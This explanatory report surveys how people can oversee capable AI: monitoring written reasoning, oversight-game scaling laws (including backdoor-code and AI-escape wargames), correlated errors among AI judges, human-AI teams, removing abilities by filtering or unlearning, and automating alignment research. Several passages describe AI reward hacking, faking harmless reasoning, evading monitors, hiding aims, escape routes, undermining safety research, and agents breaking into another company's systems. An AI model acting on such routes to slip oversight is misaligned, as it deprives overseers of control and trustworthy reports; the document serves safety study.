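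Researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and kept only those that another program could learn from examples and that seemed new compared with human games. They then asked four grandmasters to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts. The players studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a new set of puzzles. All four did better on the second set than on the first.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would have improved about 6 per cent of the time. The study had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The puzzles measured whether players found AlphaZero's moves, which a player can do without being able to explain why a move is good or notice when AlphaZero is wrong. The players were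 also among the best in the world, and they were learning about a game with fixed rules that they had studied since childhood.

Xie tries something similar in mathematics, surveying the October manuscripts for proof methods that people could use elsewhere. An AI does the first reading of each family. Xie says one lemma, from a paper on a restricted type of computer circuit, has already led to a result about a broader class of circuits. The proof of that result is to appear in a separate paper. An idea can be useful in this way even if the manuscript it came from turns out to be wrong.

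An AI can produce new ideas like these faster than people can learn them. Teaching therefore seems more useful for preparing a few expert overseers than for checking every output.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Such signs appeared in the reasoning of the OpenAI model that wrote "Let's hack" during training. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, a property called monitorability. Such assessments can count only the misbehaviour that testers already know about.

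Written reasoning is useful for control only if people can follow it and it includes whatever determined the answer. A readable account may leave out the real reason, much as OpenAI's readable Navier–Stokes paper gives a different argument from the one that Lean checked. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, they may teach it to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing how it behaves.

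The model's reasoning is also long. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI published summaries of it for only ten of the 372 families. Even complete records would not have helped most readers, who were already struggling with the finished papers.

### Where strength in formal reasoning helps control

People can most easily control an AI's strength in formal reasoning when they write the statement to be proved, have a proof checker examine the proof, and rely only on what the statement guarantees. Under those conditions, even a hostile AI that is far better than people at mathematics could not get an invalid proof accepted unless the checker had a flaw, though it could refuse to find a proof or pretend that it couldn't.

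People could also use this strength to make other systems safer. For example, they could ask an AI for software along with a proof that no outsider can read the software's memory, which would close off some of the routes that hackers use. They would still have to state correctly what the proof should show, and the hardware would have to behave as the proof assumes.

A proof checker no longer protects people once the system can act outside it. An AI that is good at formal reasoning will probably also be good at finding flaws in code, and if it has network access, the checker can't stop it from exploiting them. A hundred verified proofs also don't show that the system's next business plan is honest, because the checker rejects false proofs whatever the system is trying to do.

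## Can other AI systems do the checking that people cannot?

Where no proof checker applies and people can't keep up, developers can give some of the checking to other AI systems, as the software company that automated most of its code review did. But AI checkers often make the same mistakes as one another, so adding more of them helps less than it seems to. People make somewhat different mistakes, so they can improve the checking even where they are less accurate than AI, though most human–AI teams have gained little from this difference.

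Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. In one approach, an AI critic points out flaws in another system's work. In another approach, called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

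### Overseeing a stronger system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch, judge or stop an opponent. They gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

S is the opponent's rating and O is the overseer's. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time.

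The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
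|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | Overseer | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

These estimates assume that developers can use a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks one that is stronger still, and every check has to succeed. Suppose that overseers rate 400 points above opponents of equal general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either rating. An overseer then has a 50 per cent chance against a system 400 points more capable. With one model halfway between them, each of the two checks has a 76 per cent chance, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With three checks,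 each has an 82 per cent chance, but the chance that all three succeed falls to 56 per cent because there are more checks that can fail.

In most of the games, success keeps falling as the gap widens, but in debate it levels off near 50 per cent, no better than chance. Small chances of failure also add up over many rounds of oversight.

The percentages are rough because they come from extending straight lines fitted to older models, which were only playing the part of an opponent. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and the stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because overseers found them harder to spot.

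The differences between the games are more informative, because they show that an overseer's general level doesn't determine how well it can oversee. Engels and colleagues expect ability at any game to stop mattering once a player can't improve further. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player never loses, however intelligent the opponent. A proof checker is in a similar position, even though it has no general intelligence. An overseer of code, by contrast, needs to be good at finding backdoors, which a high score for conversation or mathematics doesn't guarantee.

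### Two checkers that miss the same faults

A developer can also use several overseers at once, but how much the second adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. Suppose the first checker misses a share p of all faults and the second a share q. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

pq + ρ√[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

If two AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, 1 per cent of faults will get past both. If their misses correlate at 0.5, that share rises to 5.5 per cent. The table applies the formula to 1,000 faults, with a first checker that always misses 10 per cent.

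| Second checker | Its own misses | Correlation with the first | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AI | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Similar AI | 10% | 0.5 | 55 |
| Identical AI | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Person with different blind spots | 20% | 0.1 | 32 |

The person misses twice as many faults as the similar AI, but the team with the person misses fewer than the team with the similar AI. A weaker overseer with an unusual profile can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that resembles the first overseer.

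This calculation assumes that someone investigates everything either checker flags and reaches the right answer. A second checker also adds false alarms. If two independent checkers each wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work, together they flag almost 10 per cent of it.

### AI models make similar mistakes

In practice, the misses of leading AI models are far from independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

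κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the simplest version, two checkers agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent checkers that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on 82 per cent of questions. The similar pair in the example agrees on 91 per cent, so κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer. It is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their answers converge.

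They used it to test AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Nine judges marked answers from a range of models without seeing the correct solutions, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Part of this link is legitimate, because good judges resemble good models, but it remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one of Alibaba's large Qwen models marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model's 67 per cent. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41.

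Similarity also limits what a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the strong model improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training. Its average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the supervisor's 79.2. Some of the gain came from questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model missed even when trained on correct answers instead of the supervisor's.

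Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, which is bad for oversight. This held even between models from different developers, and harder questions explained little of the increase in similarity.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Kim and colleagues also showed that an AI judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and rejects a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. The judge therefore overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones, which most need an accurate overseer.

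### How much a panel of AI judges adds

Developers often try to get round these problems by letting several AI judges vote. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, barely above its best member's 71.8, and on two other tests it did worse than its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Human annotators on the three tests were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. However,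 Kohli counted any departure from the human majority as an error, which may have favoured the human annotators.

Newer models' errors are still correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation of 0.5 in the two-checker example is therefore realistic for leading models.

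Hossain and colleagues also tested something close to the weaker checker in that example. The errors of leading models and of much weaker, freely downloadable ones correlated at only 0.07. Adding five weak models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. The three leading models from different companies were more accurate by themselves, at 93.3 per cent. But on a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested. Diversity helps, but a simple majority vote can lose that benefit by letting weak judges outvote strong ones.

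Choosing AI judges from different companies does not reliably prevent them from making the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check product labels. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the panel outperformed every individual judge. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes were about as similar across companies as within one. Nobody has established why the mistakes are so similar, though shared training text is an obvious possible explanation.

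The average correlation between pairs of judges also understates how often every judge is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed together on about 3 per cent of questions, far more than that average would predict, and no way of counting their votes could have recovered the right answer to those questions.

The problem extends to the plans and strategies that people find hardest to check. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three AI models' errors in forecasting events correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters. Those models are now old, but a company that asked all three about a risky plan would have learned little more than it would from asking one.

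### When people improve on an AI checker

Having different blind spots does not guarantee that people and AI will work well together. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that, on average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams were more likely to succeed when people outperformed the AI or when the AI did only part of the task.

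Later experiments on oversight suggest that a team of people and AI does better than its best member when the people are right often enough where the AI is wrong, the team can recognise those cases, and the AI's help doesn't lead people to make the same mistakes it does.

#### Different mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Panels of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. The panels were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, so a method that always picked the correct answer when either gave one would have scored 78.0 per cent.

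People's errors correlated with the models' at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, people would have corrected Sonnet on about 22 per cent of the items. Applying these correlations to the two-checker example gives a rough estimate that a person would add more than a second AI that misses 10 per cent of faults only if the person missed fewer than about 17 per cent.

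The opportunity may also be smaller in ordinary use, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which AI models often failed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with a much stronger model, GPT-5-mini, which scored 68.9 per cent while groups of people scored 49.9 per cent. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9 per cent of items. They roughly matched it on one of three tests of spotting deception but were far behind it on general knowledge and reasoning.

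#### Knowing whose answer to use

Xu and colleagues sent an item to people when the AI was unsure, but the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Combining the answers this way raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3 per cent. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even with the best rule for each combination, the teams scored on average 0.3 points below their better member.

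Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had more success with a narrower task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of human raters was right 80.6 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3 per cent and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the human answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

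The fact-checker's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, so the team could find the sentences where people were more accurate. Finding them is harder with a system that is often confidently wrong, because its worst mistakes never reach a person.

#### Help that leaves people their own judgement

Jain and colleagues then gave the raters different kinds of AI help. Search results and quotations from sources made them more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. With this help, the team's score rose to 91.3 per cent. When the raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where it was right but significantly worse where it was wrong.

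Average accuracy can hide this damage. In Shi and colleagues' study, one form of help had Gemini divide each task into parts, answer most of them and leave the rest to people. Panels with this help were right 64.5 per cent of the time overall, compared with 62.5 per cent without it. But on the items that Gemini got wrong when working alone, where human oversight matters most, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the fall. Showing people three possible answers from Sonnet had a similar effect.

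A developer who wants an independent check should therefore collect people's judgements before showing them the AI's, or show them only the evidence. Shi and colleagues suggest testing both. The right amount of help may also change with practice. Once Jain and colleagues' raters were more practised, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than no help.

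#### Using disagreement as an alarm

Most of these experiments required the team to settle on one answer immediately. But an overseer can often wait and investigate when a person and an AI disagree. That makes the team's job easier, because the team doesn't have to know in advance who is right.

It also means that people can be useful without raising average accuracy. Gaube and colleagues regard the person and the AI together outperforming either alone as the most demanding form of effective oversight, more demanding than the person taking over when a system fails or catching its errors. A reviewer who raises many false alarms about harmless code may still be worth having if they catch one back door that every AI missed.

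Investigating disagreements takes time, though, and there may be many of them. In Shi and colleagues' data, only one of the two, the people or Sonnet, was right on 28 per cent of items. Both were wrong on another 22 per cent, and where they gave the same wrong answer, there would have been no disagreement to prompt an investigation.

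## Can developers choose an AI's profile, and would it last?

Checking an AI's work takes people a lot of time, and they would have less to check if the system lacked dangerous abilities. Developers can already keep a small language model largely ignorant of a narrow subject, such as virology, with little damage to its other abilities. Doing the same with social understanding would be much harder, because nearly everything people write contains some of it. A system can also gain a missing ability later, through further training or when someone gives it the information it lacks.

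### Leaving subjects out of the training text

The most direct method is to delete the training text that teaches the ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but little that would help someone make a biological weapon. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using a public test of related but fairly harmless facts. A program searched every training document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two, a small language model checked whether it dealt with the hazardous topics. More than 90 per cent of documents did not need the second check, so the filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

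The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Their strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. The filtered models did much worse on the test of hazardous facts, and no better than guessing on one version of it. They did not do clearly worse on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

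Anyone who can download a model can retrain it on the missing subject, so the researchers also tested this. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back.

In absolute terms, this isn't much protection. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage 100 steps could probably manage thousands more. They think the training text may be harder to get than the computing power. The public datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and assembling truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

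Deleting whole documents also wastes harmless text. A news report about Syria, for example, may mention a disease in only one sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, again as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power only about thirtyfold.

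The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology, but no worse at other sciences or at subjects outside science. Filtering worked better on larger models, though Rathi and Radford warn that much larger ones might learn a dangerous ability from the few passages the filter misses.

### Removing knowledge after training

Once a model has been trained, it is too late to filter its training data, but developers can try unlearning, which is further training designed to make the model bad at a chosen subject. Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but it tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

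In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about other facts that nobody could work out from the first set. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. Since the retraining hadn't taught them those other facts, the knowledge must still have been in the models.

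Newer methods have reduced the problem but not solved it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods and found that none could prevent relearning. The method in *BLADE* (2026) works well when users rephrase their questions, but it weakens when an attacker retrains the model on the removed data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery, though still some.

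*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how little retraining can undo unlearning. It scores unlearning as 1 minus the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions. Each question has four options, so a model that only guesses would score about 0.75. A model treated with a standard unlearning method started at 0.74, as if it knew nothing about the subject. After retraining on just 60 examples, it scored 0.37, which means it answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly. A model treated with the paper's own method scored 0.64 in the same test.

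Another approach, used in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), is to train a new model from scratch on the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that the old model no longer shows should then not pass to the new one. Rathi and Radford say that this can match training on harmless data alone. But the new model takes as many training steps as the original did, so unlearning loses its main advantage, which was needing little compute.

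### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers can also choose during training where in the network a model stores what it learns about a subject. Each training example produces gradients, which are small corrections to the model's parameters. The method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) blocks some of these corrections so that what the model learns from chosen text goes into a chosen part of the network, which developers can later delete.

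In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and set that part to zero after training. The model then needed 350 steps of retraining to relearn biology, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had gone through standard unlearning needed only 50.

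The method also works when some text is mislabelled, which matters because no filter will find every dangerous passage. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The labelled stories made one part of the network specialise in Spanish, and most of what the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish stories was stored there too. After the researchers deleted that part, the remaining network was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it.

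Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each affected layer of the network adds up the outputs of its parts:

output = core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + m₃ × module₃ + m₄ × module₄

Each module can be switched on (m = 1) or off (m = 0), so four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 profiles from a single training run. A company could turn on the virology module for a vetted virologist and leave it off for everyone else. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering the training data. To offer five profiles by filtering, the researchers had to train five models, at five times the cost.

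| Experiment | What it removed | Cost to other abilities | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | No clear loss | Up to 10,000 steps |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as much text as after unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | About 5% more computing power for the same general performance | 350 steps, compared with 50 after unlearning |
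| Roland and colleagues | Any of four technical subjects | Small | About the same as filtering, against a small attack |

All these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and most of the evidence concerns how well they predict text or answer questions, not what they can do as agents. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would blur the boundaries between modules. With removable modules, unlike with filtering, the developer still has the complete model, so a thief, or an AI with access to the developer's files, could switch the missing ability back on.

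### Narrow services and systems without goals

Developers could avoid building a general system instead of removing parts of one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Together they could do everything people want from a general AI, but no single service would need a broad profile or long-term aims. AlphaFold is close to the kind of service he had in mind. But large jobs need something to coordinate the services. If an AI does this, the combined system has all their abilities, and its overseers face the same problem they would with a general AI.

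The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building AI that doesn't pursue goals. Their "Scientist AI", described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would explain observations and answer questions but wouldn't act in the world. People could use it for scientific research, as a check on the plans of other AI systems, and to help build more intelligent AI safely.

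One precaution is to train the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world, so it can't improve its score by changing the world. Another is to restrict it to counterfactual questions. Suppose a health ministry asks how many people will catch flu next winter. The ministry will act on the forecast, which may change the number, so a system could word its forecast to make it come true. The ministry can prevent this by asking how many people would catch flu if nobody ever read the forecast.

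A Scientist AI could still understand people very well, so its overseers would be relying on its lack of goals, not on its ignorance. That lack might not last, because someone could build an agent by combining the system with a simple program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries out that action.

### Could developers remove social understanding?

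The experiments in filtering out hazardous facts succeeded partly because few documents contain those facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering has been less successful against toxic language. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the training text, but not for propensities, which don't require precise knowledge.

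Understanding people is an ability, not a propensity, but models learn it from a large share of their training text. Novels and advice columns show how people think and feel, and even a product review shows what annoys customers. Deleting every word about thoughts and feelings wouldn't be enough to prevent this learning. The sentence "She took an umbrella, but it stayed dry all day" contains no such words, yet it shows that people act on what they expect and can be wrong.

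Models can also learn from small amounts of data. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They tested filters that removed up to half of all tokens and found that those removing the most made models worse at everything. A filter for social understanding would probably have to remove even more.

Removable modules have the same difficulty. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. In a test with children's stories, a model with one topic switched off still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model about 60 per cent of the way through training, presumably because most of what it needed was ordinary English. Removing a module for social understanding would probably leave even more of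 the ability in the core.

Developers might do better to filter out a narrower set of training documents, those that explain how AIs are overseen, for instance how overseers monitor an AI's written reasoning or set traps to test its honesty. This knowledge helps an AI evade oversight, and comparatively few documents contain it. Rathi and Radford think their results probably extend to filtering such text, though they haven't tested it. A model trained without it could still lie well, but it would have less information about how it might be caught. It would also be less useful for research on oversight.

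### How a missing ability returns

Even if developers successfully remove knowledge from a model, the removal may not last once people start using the system. The easiest way to restore the knowledge is to include it in the model's input. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. Adding a safeguard after training made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence they tested worked when they combined passages with retraining.

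A search tool can also give an AI the dangerous information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues note that this may matter little for misuse, because a person who could find the dangerous text with the model's help could also find it alone. That reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control, where the AI itself is looking for the information. Keeping an AI ignorant therefore also requires restricting what it can read and which tools it can use.

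Further training is slower but more thorough, and how hard it is depends on the subject. Good text on dangerous biology is scarce and expensive, while text about people is everywhere. An AI that began with a poor model of people could therefore improve it by reading its own email, if it could learn from what it read. Current models lose most of what they read once a task ends, which slows this down. Better long-term memory would remove that protection, even if nobody decided to teach the AI about people.

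Finally, an AI can make up for a weakness by cooperating with other systems. One that is poor at writing to people, for example, can pass the job to one that is good at it. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A developer who limits one system's profile therefore also has to consider which other systems it can reach.

### The pressure to build broad systems

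A developer that leaves abilities out risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A model without medical knowledge is useless to a doctor, and one that misreads people is a poor assistant for almost anyone. Filtering may also hold back a model's general development. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough computing power, using no filter can work best, although it studies filters that remove low-quality text rather than dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such effect when they removed a narrow subject, so the pressure to keep knowledge in should be weakest where few customers need it. Even for such knowledge, Roland and colleagues expect that leading developers may not want the extra complexity of removable modules.

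Rohin Shah's more modest proposal, to favour AI for physics and engineering over sales and marketing, would be easier to follow under this pressure. A company could do this with an ordinary language model by choosing which tasks to train it on and which products to sell.

Shah made the proposal in 2021, and models have since learned to out-argue champion debaters. Following it now wouldn't remove that skill, but it could keep further training from improving it. Developers would also lose a lot of business, since selling things is a large part of what companies pay for. Research funders and governments may find the proposal easier to follow than AI companies do, because they can spend their money on AI for science.

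### Setting limits ability by ability

Developers that build broad systems can still treat some abilities with more caution than others. The major companies have safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each and require stronger protections once a model reaches it. In 2025, as O'Brien and colleagues recount, Anthropic turned on such protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google DeepMind warned that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach one of the danger thresholds in its framework.

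Separate thresholds for each ability work well for misuse, because a person can supply whatever the model lacks. For example, someone with a laboratory may need only the model's knowledge of viruses. Separate thresholds work less well for loss of control, because an AI acting alone may need several abilities at once. Morris and colleagues' argument is therefore a reason to monitor a model's weakest abilities as well as its strongest.

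Suppose a company sets a threshold of 8 out of 10 for each of three abilities. Its current model scores 7 in hacking, 7 in research and 2 in carrying out long plans. Its next model scores 7, 7 and 6. Neither model reaches a threshold, so this rule requires the same protections for both. But the weakest ability has risen from 2 to 6, which matters for any escape route that needs all three. A second rule could catch this, for example by requiring stronger protections whenever all three scores reach 5.

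Such a rule should cover only the abilities that a particular route requires, because weakness in other abilities won't stop the system from taking that route. Testers should also measure its weakest abilities with the tools and memory it will have in use, because these may raise the lowest scores most.

### A period when AI is useful but can't escape

Some researchers see unevenness as an opportunity. If AI becomes good at safety research before it can escape control, people can use it to prepare for more dangerous systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the general case for this in *AI for AI Safety* (2025), calling the range between these two levels of capability a "sweet spot". The aim is for each generation of AI to improve alignment and oversight quickly enough to keep the next under control.

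How long an AI can do useful safety research before it becomes able to escape depends on which abilities develop first. Suppose, on an invented scale, that it can do this research once its coding reaches 6, but can escape only when its coding, hacking and long-term planning have all reached 6. If coding and hacking are at 6, and planning is at 3 and gains a point every four months, people have a year before it can escape. They would have no time if all three abilities reached 6 at once, or if coding got there last.

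Safety research could lengthen the period. If better containment raised the planning score needed for escape to 8, the period would grow from a year to 20 months. But the same AI can also speed up research on making AI more capable. If planning then gained a point every two months, the period would shrink to 10 months. Carlsmith sees this as a race between two feedback loops, one improving safety and the other improving capability. People can influence the race by choosing how much of the AI's work goes into each.

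The period is also riskier than this suggests, because coding and hacking are closely related. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems by July 2026. An AI that can do useful safety research may therefore already be able to get past technical barriers. If so, people would have to rely on its other weaknesses to regain control.

### Can AI do safety research?

AI can already help with some alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that finds and reduces failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published the following month, examines whether language models can help researchers keep up with AI's rapid progress. Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers on an open problem in oversight, how to train a strong model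 using only a weaker model's supervision.

The broadest test came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten common failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to users who try to get round a model's rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and tried again. They had to improve several safety scores at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

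The agents succeeded on all ten. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. If a model had started at 60 out of 100, for example, the agents would have raised its score to 94 and the human researchers to 68. The best methods also worked on safety tests that the agents had not seen and on models more than four times as large. They also held up when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with users who try to provoke bad behaviour.

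The unseen tests matter because an agent that improves a score by trial and error may learn to game it. The comparison with people is harder to interpret because the agents reached their result through repeated testing. Their lead may come partly from trying more ideas rather than having better ones. The work also comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme and uses Anthropic's models, so independent replication would be valuable.

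The agents could make progress this way because Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. That fits the profile of today's models, which are strongest where a computer can score the answer. Many of the most important questions about control can't be scored this way. For example, if a new training method removes every kind of deception that a benchmark measures, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned kinds that the benchmark doesn't measure.

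In another essay, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Carlsmith treats this kind of conceptual work as harder to automate safely than experimental work, because people have fewer ways to check the results. For example, an AI might write a convincing argument that a certain design will never resist correction. Researchers can't test every future case, and if the AI understands them well, the fact that it convinced them is weaker evidence that the argument is right. An AI trying to undermine the research would have its best chance in conceptual work, where a subtle mistake could go unnoticed for years.

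Researchers can score part of this work. For example, they could train a model to pursue a hidden aim, then ask an AI to find it. Because they know the answer, they can grade the AI's methods and reject those that don't work. A method that reliably finds planted aims would be useful, but it might still miss an aim that arose in ordinary training, especially if the model had information about how researchers look for hidden aims.
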